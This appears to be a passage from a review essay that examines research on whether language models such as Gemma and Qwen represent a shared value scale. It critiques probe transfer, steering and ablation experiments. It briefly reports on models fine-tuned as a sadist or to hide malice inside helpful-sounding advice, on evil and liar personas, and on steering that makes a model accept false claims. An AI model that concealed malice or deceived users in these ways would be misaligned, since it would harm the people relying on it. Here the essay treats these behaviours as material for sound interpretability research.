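The boundaries between topics are also loose. One coding task opens with the definition of coprime integers, and one mathematics task is about colliding steel balls. A probe trained without the mathematics tasks would therefore still be trained on some number theory. When Gilg and colleagues had two language models label the same tasks, the models agreed on 88 per cent of the tasks given labels that both models used. Some tasks that closely resemble a held-out topic probably stayed in the training set under another label.

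Two of the 14 topics are also catch-all categories, one of them made up of leftover tasks from STRESS-TEST. Leaving out a catch-all category is closer to leaving out a random sample than to leaving out a kind of option.

Grouping the topics would make the test harder. For example, researchers could train a probe only on mathematics and coding, where answers are usually right or wrong, and test it on fiction, advice and persuasive writing. If the correlation stayed near 0.8, the evidence for a shared scale would be much stronger than when the training data includes 13 neighbouring topics.

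### Probes for outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues used a wider range of options. Their 500 outcomes include receiving a kayak, spending three hours on an infographic, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking Earth. They trained linear probes to predict each outcome's utility score and its spread from a language model's activations as it processed a description of that outcome alone. They then used the predicted scores to predict which outcome in each pair the model would choose.

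The probe did little better than chance in the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, but in Llama-3.3-70B its accuracy approached that of utility scores fitted directly to the choices. Errors were generally lower in larger models and at later layers. Mazeika and colleagues take this as evidence that utility representations exist inside large models.

But they held out random pairs of outcomes rather than whole outcomes, so they did not train on one kind of outcome and test on another. With about 9,000 comparisons for 500 outcomes, each outcome appeared in about 36 comparisons, so both outcomes in a test pair would normally have appeared in training with other partners.

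This makes the probe's accuracy hard to interpret. A linear probe with several thousand weights can usually fit any 500 numbers exactly, even random ones, unless a penalty on the weights prevents it. A probe that fit the utility scores this way could predict choices between new pairs of the same outcomes about as well as the scores do. Accuracy may also improve with model size partly because small models choose less consistently, which makes their choices harder to predict.

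The same data could support a much better transfer test. The outcomes fall into families, such as possessions, jobs, hours of work and world events, and the models have already chosen between outcomes from different families. Researchers could train a probe on possessions and world events, then test whether it correctly ranks hours of work against them. This would come closer to testing for a shared value scale than any comparison between topics of chatbot requests.

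### Points, pain and pleasure

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, studied a much smaller set of choices, and their study has a similar limitation. They traced how Gemma-2-9B, a smaller Google model, trades points against pain or pleasure described only in the prompt. The model was told to maximise its points, and it received 1, 2 or 3 points by choosing that number. Some prompts added that choosing 3 would cause pain, and others that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. The stated intensity ranged from 1 to 10 or from "extremely mild" to "excruciating".

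Without these additions, the model reliably maximised points. With them, it almost never chose 3 when that would bring pain, and it often gave up a point for pleasure. Linear probes separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly, starting in the first layers. At the final token, the best probes at each site explained 64 to 83 per cent of the variance in numerical intensity.

These figures are not evidence of transfer, because Bianco and Shiller trained and scored each probe on the same prompts and make no claim about new ones. The prompts follow one template, with ten numbers and eight verbal descriptions each for pain and pleasure, so there are only 36 distinct versions. A linear probe with thousands of weights can almost always separate 36 examples perfectly, whatever their labels.

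A probe could also tell the pain and pleasure prompts apart by their wording. Every pain prompt contains the word "pain" and every pleasure prompt contains "pleasure", so counting words should be enough to separate them. The study's word-count baseline scored only 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it probably understates how much a probe could learn from the words alone.

Bianco and Shiller also changed the activations along the direction from pain to pleasure. Only large changes shifted the balance between 2 and 3, and the shift was modest. This suggests that the direction has some influence on the choice, but it does not show that points and pain share a scale. The number of points for each option never varied, so they could not find a value code for points to compare with one for pain.

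A small change to the design would make it a transfer test that also separates value from intensity. Researchers could train a probe on pain prompts alone, to predict how strongly the model avoids each level of pain, and then apply it to pleasure prompts. As the stated pleasure grows, the probe's predictions of avoidance should fall if it tracks value, but rise if it tracks only the intensity number in the prompt.

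## Does the probe read the model's own valuation, and does that valuation affect its choices?

A probe that transfers between topics could still be reading a property of the task that correlates with value, such as how much creativity the task requires. Researchers can test for this by changing what the model prefers while keeping the task the same. A request for a limerick about cheddar has the same length, difficulty and subject whether or not the model likes cheese. A probe that reads only those features should therefore give the same score in both cases, while a probe that reads the model's valuation should give a higher score when the model likes cheese.

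Language models complicate this reasoning, because the activations at the end of a message depend on everything in it, including any instruction that comes before the task. It helps to split a probe's reading into three parts:

reading = task part + prompt part + joint part

The part of the probe's reading that depends only on the task cancels when researchers subtract the reading for the same task without the prompt. The part that depends only on the prompt is the same for every task, so it cancels when they compare two tasks under the same prompt. The remaining part depends on both the task and the prompt. It would include a valuation that changes with the prompt, but also a description of how the two texts relate, such as "this task concerns something described as enjoyable in the prompt".

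### Telling the model what it likes

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* gives the fullest account of the simplest test. Gilg and colleagues chose eight subjects, including cheese, cats, gardening and rainy weather, and wrote six tasks about each. For each subject they also wrote one prompt telling Gemma that it loved the subject and another telling it the opposite, such as "You hate cheese". They then measured how much each prompt changed Gemma's probability of choosing a task and the reading of a probe trained without any such prompts. The two changes had a correlation of about 0.95 on tasks about the subject named in the prompt, and 0.65 across all tasks. They found the same pattern in Qwen.

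A correlation of 0.95 is easier to reach than it may seem, because half the prompts made a subject more attractive and half made it less so, and a probe that only told these two groups apart would score very well. If 90 per cent of the variance in Gemma's behaviour lay between the two groups, such a probe would reach √0.9, or about 0.95, without predicting which cheese task gained most.

A second measurement covers the whole ranking. The researchers collected new choices under each prompt and fitted new utility scores, which had a correlation of only 0.11 with Gemma's usual ones. The original probe predicted the new scores at 0.63. Could it have done this without responding to the prompt at all? Suppose its readings stayed the same and had a correlation of ρ with the old scores, and that the old scores had a correlation of r with the new ones. Its correlation with the new scores could then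 be no higher than

ρr + √(1 − ρ²) · √(1 − r²)

With ρ = 0.86 (the probe's usual accuracy) and r = 0.11, the limit is 0.60, and the probe slightly exceeded it. With unchanged readings, it could have reached the limit only if its errors about the old preferences lined up perfectly with the new ones. So unless the probe was much less accurate than usual on these tasks, its readings must have changed with the prompt in the right direction.

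### Setting two preferences against each other

The next tests combined a subject with an unrelated kind of task, as in a mathematics problem about cheese. Gemma normally prefers mathematics, so a prompt that makes it hate cheese conflicts with that preference. Across eight subjects, changes in the probe's reading and in Gemma's choices had a correlation of 0.86.

In a stricter version, each prompt contained both preferences, such as loving cheese and finding mathematics tedious, and a paired prompt reversed them. Across 48 such prompts, the correlation was 0.88. The two preferences conflict on a task like a mathematics problem about cheese, so the model has to weigh one against the other, and the probe followed the outcome. However, the 0.88 also covers tasks that involved only the subject or only the type of task named in the prompt, which are no harder than the first test. A correlation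 for the conflicted tasks alone would better measure how well the probe tracks a trade-off.

For the smallest change, the researchers wrote pairs of ten-sentence biographies for the model to adopt. Each pair differed only in the final sentence, which expressed either fascination or boredom with a subject, such as TED talks on AI. They then compared the probe's readings under the two versions for 50 tasks, one of which was about that subject. That task ranked first by the difference in readings in 36 of 40 comparisons, compared with less than one expected by chance. In the other four, it came second to a similar task. For Qwen, it ranked first in 26 of 28.

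Gilg and colleagues argue that this edit should not change a descriptive probe's output, since nine of the ten sentences and all the tasks stay the same. That is true if the probe describes only the task, but not if it responds to the relation between the task and the changed sentence.

### Is the probe matching prompts to tasks?

All of these results would also follow if the probe detected a match between the prompt and the task. A shared word would not be enough, because both versions of the biography mention the same subject. But a network that understands text will represent whether a sentence is favourable about a subject and whether a task concerns that subject, and it could combine these facts without valuing anything.

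*The Truth Was Never Gone* identifies a problem with truth probes that also applies here. If two labels agree on every example, those examples can't show which one a probe measures. In the cheese tests, what the model prefers nearly always matches what the prompt tells it to prefer, so researchers need cases where the two differ.

Matching between tasks and a character description cannot fully explain the probe's predictions. The probe learned from tasks with no prompt in front of them, so there was no character description to match, and it predicts Gemma's ordinary preferences at 0.867. It might still combine ordinary descriptive features with a feature for matches, if the two happen to lie along similar directions.

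Preferences stored in a model's weights offer a better test. Gilg and colleagues used versions of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had fine-tuned to have characters such as sarcastic, poetic or loving, so no prompt described the character. They trained a probe on the ordinary model and applied it to each version. For all 11 characters in the comparison, the probe predicted the character's utility scores better than the ordinary model's scores did. The gain was largest for a character trained to hide malice in helpful-sounding advice, whose scores had a correlation of −0.14 with the ordinary model's scores and 0.25 with the probe's predictions. This is the strongest evidence against the match reading, although the researchers picked the best layer separately for each character, which inflates the result.

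*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) studies a different signal, a direction that tracks whether the model is on course to succeed. Its results show why it matters where in the text a reading is taken. After finding the direction, Jiang and colleagues trained 50 versions of Qwen3-8B to pick one favourite word from a list. When the favourite word appeared as the model's answer, it had the highest reading of the words on offer in 36 per cent of trials, up from 21 per cent before training. There was no such rise when the word appeared in the user's list, and raising a word's reading there did not make the model pick it more often. The trained preference therefore changed the model's confidence after choosing, not a value attached to the option beforehand. Gilg and colleagues' probe reads the user's message before any answer exists, so this explanation does not directly apply to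 it.

The match reading can also be compatible with a shared value scale. Suppose a network computes how well each task suits the character it is playing, does this for every kind of task, and chooses the task with the higher number. That number would be a common currency by any functional definition. The match reading is a rival explanation only if the match covers just the subjects a prompt mentions, or if the network does not use it to choose.

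### Predicting what other personas prefer

A persona prompt describes a character in a paragraph, and the model has to infer most of the character's preferences. Gilg and colleagues tried 15 persona prompts on 500 tasks and also measured Aura, an AI character that believes it has experiences. They chose six personas with different preferences: Aura, a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, and an evil character who takes pleasure in suffering. The seventh persona was the Assistant, which is Gemma with no persona prompt.

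If the Assistant-trained probe measured just the Assistant's preferences, its readings should match another persona's preferences only as far as the two personas agree. The evil persona departs from this most clearly. Its utility scores had a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's but +0.243 with the probe's predictions. In all 42 pairings of a training persona with a different test persona, the probe's predictions had a higher correlation with the test persona's utility scores than the training persona's scores did.

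This baseline is easier to beat than it appears. Suppose the Assistant and another persona both like long tasks, but the Assistant likes mathematics as much as the other persona dislikes it. If length and mathematics vary independently and affect utility equally, the two personas' utility scores would be uncorrelated. A probe that read only length would still have a correlation of 0.71 with each persona's scores, although its readings would be the same for both.

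By the formula above, with ρ = 0.867 and r = −0.146, a probe with fixed readings could reach at most 0.37 on the evil persona, so 0.243 is possible. To reach 0.243, the probe's errors about the Assistant would need a correlation of 0.75 with the part of the evil persona's preferences that is unrelated to the Assistant's. This is unlikely, because some of those errors are just noise in the utility scores. A simple control would settle the question: researchers could apply the probe to the same tasks without the persona prompt and measure how well those readings predict the evil persona's choices.

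Transfer across personas tests something different from transfer across topics. A model could value every kind of task on one scale as the Assistant and on another, differently encoded, as the slacker, so a probe's failure to transfer between them would not be evidence against a shared scale within either persona. Success is informative mainly because the personas have different preferences over the same tasks, so task content alone can't easily explain the result.

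### How much carries over?

The malicious characters are the most useful comparison, because their preferences differ most from the Assistant's. The results for them disagree:

| Character | Model | How the researchers set it | Transfer from the ordinary model's probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil persona | Gemma-3-27B | Prompt | 0.24 |
| Sadist (earlier report) | Gemma-3-27B | Prompt | −0.16 |
| Villain (earlier report) | Gemma-3-27B | Prompt | 0.38 |
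| Hidden malice | Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning | 0.25 |
| Sadist | Qwen-3.5-122B | Fine-tuning | −0.10 |

The first two rows describe the same character, Damien Kross, who values cruelty for its own sake. The two write-ups used different samples of tasks and read adjacent positions and layers, but these differences don't obviously explain the change of sign. The +0.243 is weak evidence until someone replicates it. The earlier report also found that a probe trained on the villain predicted the sadist at 0.68, so the two malicious characters shared something that the Assistant's probe had missed.

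The fine-tuned sadist is the clearest failure of transfer, with swapped-probe correlations of −0.10 and +0.05. The training worked, since Qwen picked the harmful task in 78 per cent of the relevant test pairs after 1,485 examples. The sadist's own probe reached 0.71, so its preferences were readable, but not in the same way. Refusals made its utility scores noisier, which can only shrink a correlation, but the 0.71 result suggests that a shared code would still have been detectable. The cause of the failure is uncertain because this experiment used a different model, method and character from the one with Gemma's evil persona. It therefore does not show that fine-tuning in general breaks the transfer, and the Llama characters suggest that it need not.

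Even where transfer succeeds, the probe's readings still depend heavily on its training persona. Across the 30 combinations that leave out the Assistant, the readings had an average correlation of 0.67 with the training persona's utility scores and only 0.43 with the active persona's. If the utility scores of two personas typically have a correlation of about 0.2, the readings depend about twice as strongly on the training persona's preferences as on the active persona's. If the probe read only the active persona's valuation, its readings would not depend on the training persona. The probe therefore seems to mix a fixed description of tasks with a smaller part that changes with the persona.

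The asymmetric transfer between personas, with a median gap of 0.19, is consistent with this. The poor alignment of the probes' weights is too, with a highest cosine of 0.31, though low cosines are weak evidence by themselves.

### Harmful tasks under an evil persona

Gilg and colleagues also tested whether the probe would score harmful requests above harmless ones under an evil persona. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless rewrites, supplied a reply that carried out each request, and applied the probe at the end of the reply. Harmful requests scored an average of 4.52 points below the harmless ones under Gemma's Assistant persona, but 1.15 points above them under the evil persona. For a probe on the text encoder, given the same conversations, the gap shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but did not reverse. The encoder's readings can reverse, as they did for true and false statements after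 an instruction to lie. The contrast suggests that Gemma represents more about the evil persona's attitude than the words of the conversation easily reveal.

But the reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. In Qwen at the same position, and in both models at the end of the user's message, the gap shrank towards zero without crossing it. The researchers trained Gemma's probe and compared the personas at the end of the user's message, so a probe that read the evil persona's liking for harmful tasks should have reversed there too. The mixture described above should instead shrink the gap, because its fixed part still lowers the scores of harmful tasks.

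Gilg and colleagues have accordingly narrowed their claim. In the abstract listed for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they called the preference representation "largely shared across personas". In the current version, they claim only that "some preference information transfers across the prompted personas we test", which is the wording the data support.

### Steering Gemma's choices

A probe may be able to read a valuation that the network doesn't use. *Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that a direction can carry information about a variable without governing later choices, and treats readout combined with steering as a stronger test than either alone.

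Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma 150 pairs of tasks, each in both orders. At layer 23, they added the probe's direction to the activations for one task's text and subtracted it from the activations for the other. At the strongest setting, 6 per cent of the usual size of the activations, Gemma chose the boosted task about 99 per cent of the time. With the signs reversed, it chose that task about 1 per cent of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose the 6 per cent limit after seeing the results, but an effect this large does not depend on the exact cut-off.

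The earlier report found a shift of only about 17 percentage points on pairs where Gemma was already undecided. The shift was probably smaller because that experiment used a direction from layer 31, where preferences are easiest to read, whereas steering works best between layers 17 and 26. Gemma seems to have largely finished comparing the tasks by the later layers.

Steering also had a similar effect when one task was harmful and the other benign, which would not happen if the direction affected choices only within one family. The same Assistant-trained direction controlled the choices of all six other personas, shifting how often they chose the boosted task from about 5 to 95 per cent on average. It could make the evil persona choose a benign task over a harmful one. This is evidence against the direction representing obedience to the persona prompt, since more obedience should have pushed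 the evil persona towards harm.

A reader of the earlier report suggested that the probe's direction might mark text likely to be the focus of what comes next, rather than the model's valuation. The reply was that the probe learned from single tasks, with no choice in view. That answers the objection for the probe's readings, but steering could still work by making one task more prominent in the prompt. Gilg and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out this explanation.

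Strong steering also cannot show that different families share a unit, because a big enough push will decide any pair. Weak steering could. In Thurstone's formula, steering should act like an addition to the gap between two utility scores:

P(steered task) = Φ(gap + k·c)

Here c is the steering strength and k is the number of utility points added per unit of strength. For an evenly matched pair, raising the chance of choosing the steered task from 50 to 99 per cent at c = 0.06 means a shift of 2.33 points, so k is about 39. A task that starts one point behind should then be chosen half the time at c = 0.026. If Gemma has a shared value scale along this direction, k should be the same whether the choice is between two mathematics tasks, two stories, or a mathematics task and a story. Researchers could estimate k for each kind of pair using steering too weak to make the choice nearly certain.

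When the researchers steered only one of two benign tasks, weakening it could stop Gemma from choosing it at all, but boosting it made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it. On a scale where only differences matter, boosting and weakening a task by the same amount should have equal and opposite effects on an evenly matched pair. The researchers suggest that Gemma already values most ordinary tasks about as highly as it can. If so, the scale has a ceiling, and equal steps along the direction do not always change value by the same amount. When at least one task was harmful, the two effects were nearly equal in size.

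Success in steering one kind of choice is also weak evidence that other kinds can be steered. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) found that steering with emotional valence left hidden traces that shifted later choices in five of seven models, but not robustly in Gemma-3-27B.

### Why did steering fail in Qwen?

The same method had little effect on Qwen's choices, changing them by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Yet the probe predicted utility scores better in Qwen than in Gemma (0.946 against 0.874 at the relevant layers). Steering up to 40 times as hard changed Qwen's choices by 5 to 17 points, with no clear trend. The test used only ten pairs of tasks and six layers.

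One explanation is that Qwen's probe reads something that accompanies value but doesn't affect the model's choices. Another is that the intervention didn't suit the model. Qwen-3.5-122B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and Gilg and colleagues cite work that found steering along a single direction has weak effects in such models.

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) give a more general reason to doubt the intervention. They studied 50 concepts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that the output responds strongly to changes along only a few dozen directions, about 1 per cent of those available, and that these directions vary with the context. Linear probes often pick directions with little influence because they are trained only to detect concepts accurately. Restricting the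 probes to influential directions raised the median effect of steering by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model, and reduced accuracy in detecting the concept by only 3 per cent.

So an accurate probe can fail to steer a network even when the network uses the property the probe reads. This makes the result in Qwen weak evidence against a shared scale there, but it leaves probe readings as the only evidence for one. A probe restricted in this way would be a sensible next test.

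### Choosing without the direction

Steering shows that a direction can affect choices. Researchers test whether the network depends on that direction by removing it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard method, which is to find a property's direction with a probe, delete it, and use the change in the model's performance to estimate how much the property contributed.

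Gilg and colleagues deleted the preference direction from the activations of every token and asked Gemma to choose again. Its most frequent choice stayed the same for 98 to 99 per cent of pairs, even when they deleted the direction at layer 23, where steering is strongest. Deleting a random direction changed more choices, in some cases leaving as few as 75 per cent the same. This comparison is hard to interpret because deleting some of the random directions may have removed more of the activations than deleting the preference direction did.

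A direction can thus be enough to control a choice without being necessary for it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the language a model writes in. Adding one direction reliably switched the output language, but removing it did not completely erase the model's information about which language to use. The network probably spreads this information over several directions, of which the probe finds one.

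But the deletion result is harder to reconcile with a shared scale than this explanation suggests, because the deleted direction was the only one that transferred well to unfamiliar topics. If that direction carries Gemma's only general valuation, and Gemma chooses almost exactly as before without it, then Gemma's ordinary choices may rest on the remaining topic-specific features, as they would if it used family-specific heuristics. The direction could still influence choices when researchers push it far beyond its normal range.

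There are three reasons not to go that far yet. After a deletion at one layer, later layers may rebuild the value from other information. Deleting a single direction out of 5,376 may also remove too little, as Gilg and colleagues note, so they suggest deleting several at once. Finally, their measure counts only which task Gemma picked most often in three attempts, so a pair whose preference fell from 95 to 70 per cent would usually count as unchanged.

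A sharper version of this test would use only close choices and compare pairs from the same topic with pairs from different topics. If Gemma uses family-specific rules to choose within a topic and a shared scale to choose between topics, deleting the scale should disrupt choices between topics but not choices within one.

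## Could the transferring direction represent something broader than value?

A value probe should score options, which are things a system can choose or decline. If a probe also gives systematic readings for facts, opinions and moods, it may be detecting approval, agreement or a pleasant tone. All three usually correlate with value, so a probe for any of them could also transfer across topics. For example, Gemma's least favourite tasks are harmful requests, which the model tends to refuse and which mostly describe unpleasant things.

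A broad signal could still serve as a shared value scale. A network might compute one general quantity, roughly how favourable something is, and use it both to judge claims and to choose between tasks. If the network chose between tasks by comparing this quantity across them, it would be a common currency for those tasks. But a broad signal makes transfer weaker evidence for a shared scale, because the signal would appear in every option family whether or not the network used it to choose.

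### True and false statements

Gilg and colleagues applied their preference probe, trained only on choices between tasks, to everyday factual claims. They kept only claims that both Gemma and Qwen had judged correctly all three times. In one version, they asked the model to say the claim, and in the other they presented it as the model's own answer to a question.

The probe gave the 500 true statements higher readings, on average, than the 500 false ones. The averages differed by about 1.9 within-group standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. If the readings are normally distributed, a random true statement scores above a random false one 91 per cent of the time in Gemma and 82 per cent in Qwen.

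Value could explain this when the prompt asks the model to say something, because saying a true sentence is a task that a model trained to be honest may prefer. Value is a less natural explanation when the answer is already given, since the model then has nothing to choose.

The probe does not simply track truth, because its gap between true and false statements went from +1.9 to −1.84 when a prompt told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar. A liar would prefer to say false things but would also endorse them, so the probe could be tracking either value or agreement. The text-encoder baseline separated true from false statements about as well as the probe did, and its readings also reversed under an instruction to lie. Much of the result may depend on information that any good representation of the text contains.

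Opinions gave a similar result. In Qwen, the probe's ranking of liberal and conservative statements reversed when the prompt changed from a Democrat to a Republican. In Gemma, the gap between the two kinds of statements was large for the Democrat and close to zero for the Republican. People agree with opinions rather than choose them as options, so agreement is a simpler explanation here than value.

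Steering also affected content that was not an option. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma routine business requests that contained an ethical problem, such as an email in which a finance chief tips off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. They also wrote harmless versions, in which other text replaced the problem. When they pushed the activations for this replacement text down along the preference direction, Gemma raised ethical concerns 49 per cent of the time, compared with never without steering. When they pushed down on neutral text elsewhere in the prompt instead, the rate was 2 per cent. The experiment used only nine scenarios, but it suggests that the direction can mark any content as good or bad.

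### One axis for the good and the true?

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, argue that language models use one general signal for many kinds of judgment. They showed Qwen2.5-14B 175 statements about values, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and asked whether it supported or opposed each one. They then used 134 of the statements, roughly balanced between support and opposition, to find the first principal component of the activations at the last token before the answer. This is the direction along which those activations varied most.

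At layer 28, this direction accounted for 26.3 per cent of the variation. Its readings correlated at 0.89 with the model's final choice, and no other component's correlation exceeded 0.3.

Lu and colleagues found directions in the same way for two other tasks. In one, the model judged whether words such as "gain" and "loss" were positive or negative. In the other, it judged whether claims such as "'a' comes before 'b' in alphabetical order" were right or wrong. Readings along the original direction correlated at 0.964 with readings along the word direction and at 0.995 with readings along the letter-order direction. The researchers named the original direction the Valence-Assent Axis because it seemed to encode both what is good (valence) and what the model accepts as true (assent). They compared it to the brain's common currency.

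The two correlations make the directions look more alike than they are. The directions themselves had correlations of only 0.556 and 0.640, which correspond to angles of about 56° and 50°. Readings can agree much better than directions when the items fall into two distinct groups, such as positive and negative words. Suppose two readings each separate the groups by s times the spread within a group, and have nothing else in common. Their correlation across all the items is

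r = s² / (s² + 4)

which is 0.96 for s = 10. The overlap between the directions is far greater than chance, but it is closer to the half-aligned codes discussed earlier than to a single code.

There is also a simpler explanation than a common currency. Nearly every task asked for a favourable or unfavourable verdict: support or oppose, positive or negative, right or wrong. The researchers took the activations just before the answer, where the network has largely settled what to say. The axis may therefore encode the coming verdict, whatever the question. Their results for the letter-order task support this. They measured how well readings along the axis predicted the model's own answers and the correct ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

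| Model | Answers correct | Predicting the model's answer | Predicting the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 51% | 1.000 | 0.706 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 69% | 0.999 | 0.719 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92% | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78% | 0.938 | 0.999 |

The axis predicted the model's own answer better than it predicted the correct answer in seven of the eight models tested. The exception was the largest, Qwen2.5-72B.

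The axis appears to represent a favourable verdict in a fairly abstract form, since its effects are not tied to a particular output word. It came from a task with the answers A and B, but steering along it also changed whether the model classified news headlines as positive or negative, with M and N as the answers, and shifted ratings on a scale from 0 to 9. Steering also worked when the model wrote out its reasoning. When steered towards "right", it accepted the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet and explained that "i" comes before "h".

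An experiment with pairs of words makes the common-currency reading less likely. Lu and colleagues asked the model to pick one word from each pair, without saying what the choice was for. Steering changed its choice between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" but had no significant effect on neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana". They added the same amount to the activations for the whole prompt, including both words. If the direction were a common currency, this would raise both options equally and should not affect the choice. The steering apparently made a positive answer more likely, rather than making one option more valuable than the other. By contrast, the steering that controlled Gemma's choices between tasks raised one task and lowered the other.

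Reversing the questions would test the simpler explanation, that the direction represents saying yes. If researchers asked whether a claim is wrong, the model would have to answer yes to reject it. A direction for saying yes would then give high readings for false claims, while a direction for accepting claims would still give high readings for true ones. To test for a shared value scale, researchers would need to give the model choices where it gives up some of one good to get more of another, which none of these tasks required.

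Other studies suggest that models can distinguish different kinds of favourable judgment. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that agreeing with a user's mistaken claim, agreeing with a correct one, and praising the user are causally separable behaviours. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) explains that agreement is about whether a model adopts a position, while praise is about how highly it rates the position or the person. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares a truth probe with one that separates false claims people believed in a character's era from claims that were false even by that era's standards. The two probes' weights were nearly orthogonal, which is only weak evidence that they differ.

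### When one kind of goodness distorts another

A probe can also transfer because the network mixes together different kinds of goodness. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 68 sentences in which the morality of an action and the number of grammatical errors varied independently. For example, a sentence about donating a kidney to a stranger and one about selling counterfeit cancer medicine each appeared in correct English and in increasingly broken versions. People's ratings of the sentences' morality and grammar had a correlation of only 0.05.

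Some models were much worse at distinguishing the two, with correlations of 0.58 for GPT-3.5, 0.46 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.33 for Gemma-2-9B. On a scale from −10 to +10, Qwen2.5-7B gave the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" an average rating of −3.77, although the sentence has no errors. Four other models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed no significant confusion of this kind.

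Moral context also distorted Qwen2.5-7B's price ratings. Cho and colleagues placed watches, clocks and other products in the background of good and bad deeds. When the model rated the products alone, its ratings correlated with their real prices at 0.78. When the products appeared in sentences about the deeds, that correlation fell to 0.24, and the ratings correlated with the morality of the deed at 0.73.

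The same confusion appeared in the activations. The researchers found a direction for good grammar by subtracting the average activations for ungrammatical sentences from those for grammatical ones, and found a moral direction in the same way. In Qwen2.5-7B, readings along the two directions correlated at up to 0.75 on the test sentences. A probe trained on grammar would therefore tend to rank kind acts above cruel ones, and in a transfer test this would look like evidence for a shared scale of goodness.

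Letting one kind of value change the rating of another is an error because a currency combines different kinds of value without changing how each is measured. A magazine editor might reject a well-written but cruel story because the cruelty lowers its overall value. If asked only about the grammar, the editor should still call it perfect. The affected models let the cruelty change the grammar rating, so any comparison that relied on that rating would count the cruelty twice.

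Cho and colleagues confirmed the interference by removing the moral component from the activations, or reversing its sign, while the models gave ratings. Grammar ratings moved closer to people's ratings. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. If the model had needed the moral direction as a common scale for expressing prices, removing it should have made the price ratings worse.

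The influence also ran mostly one way. Moral content changed the ratings of grammar and price, but grammatical errors and prices hardly affected moral ratings. If all three judgments drew on a single representation of general goodness, errors should have lowered the moral ratings too. A better explanation is that strong moral content affects the weaker signals for grammar and price.

The sign of the effect also depended on the layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, readings for moral and economic value correlated at 0.37 in an early layer and −0.80 in a middle one. A transfer test between these two kinds of value could therefore succeed in one layer and reverse in another.

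### Emotional tone and choice

Pleasant tone is a third alternative to value, and directions for emotion affect what models choose. In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) identified directions for 171 emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by comparing activations across stories that expressed different emotions, without using the model's choices. According to Berg and Kaiser's summary, these directions still predicted the model's preferences, and steering with them changed those preferences. A direction that predicts and changes preferences may therefore still have begun as a representation of emotional tone.

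Berg and Kaiser tested whether tone alone is enough to make an option attractive. They used 56 short first-person passages for each of four positive states, such as contentment and relief, and four negative ones, such as dread and frustration. Their steering direction was the difference between the average activations for positive and negative passages, with the ten main patterns of variation among neutral passages removed.

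The options were two "zones" with meaningless labels such as K7 and M2. Over 12 turns, the model wrote about its experience in each zone six times. The researchers steered it only during the turns about one zone, then switched the steering off and asked which zone it wanted to continue in. With positive steering, a model tended to choose the steered zone. It also described that zone more cheerfully, so it could have based its choice on its own descriptions.

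To rule this out, the researchers had the models write all the descriptions without steering. They then passed the finished text through the network again and steered only the turns about one zone. The text was the same in every condition, so steering changed only the intermediate results that the model stores for each token and uses when processing later ones. In one conversation with OLMo-2-32B, an open model, steering raised the odds in favour of the steered zone from about 6:1 to about 34:1.

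In five of the seven models, positive steering favoured the steered zone and negative steering disfavoured it. In those models, the directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow had smaller effects than the direction for emotional tone.

The researchers also asked which zone the model would rather avoid, which helps separate value from prominence. If steering only made a zone more noticeable, the model might name it more often in answer to both questions. If steering made the zone more valuable, the model should choose it more often to continue and less often to avoid. The effect reversed in this way in all five models. When Berg and Kaiser combined the two questions, the emotional direction had a larger effect than any of 24 random directions in all seven models.

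However, the steering seems to mark the zone as a good place for anyone, which is closer to a description of the zone than to a personal preference. When the same kind of passages described visits by someone called Maya, steering them changed the model's own choice about as much as steering passages about its own visits did, with a ratio between the two effects of 0.99 to 1.08 in the three models tested. Steering also changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had never visited either zone.

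OLMo's training stages show that a network can represent tone without using it to choose. The emotional direction hardly changed between stages (cosines above 0.995), but the base model's choices barely depended on it. That dependence emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. A probe for tone could therefore work equally well before and after this stage, even though the direction influenced choices mainly afterwards.

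### Why was Gemma an exception?

Gemma-3-27B was one of the two models without a robust effect on the choice of where to continue. Yet Gilg and colleagues' preference direction controls its choices between tasks almost completely. One explanation is that Gemma represents emotional tone and preference along different directions, and that mainly the preference direction affects its choices. This would be good evidence that the preference probe does not just read tone. But the two experiments differ in many other ways:

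| | Preference steering | Emotional steering |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the direction | Choices between tasks | Passages depicting emotions |
| Layer | 23 | 31 |
| Greatest strength, relative to typical activations | 6% | 15% |
| Steered text | Both tasks, in opposite directions | Turns about one zone |
| Link to the choice | The steered text describes the option | The model must connect a label with earlier passages |

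The layer alone could explain much of the difference, because preference steering works best in Gemma between layers 17 and 26. Weak steering is an unlikely cause, since the emotional steering was stronger relative to the activations and may even have been too strong. Gemma increasingly avoided the steered zone whichever emotional direction the researchers used, and it also responded strongly to random directions. At higher strengths, it became worse at repeating the passages about the zones, so the steering may have disrupted its memory of them.

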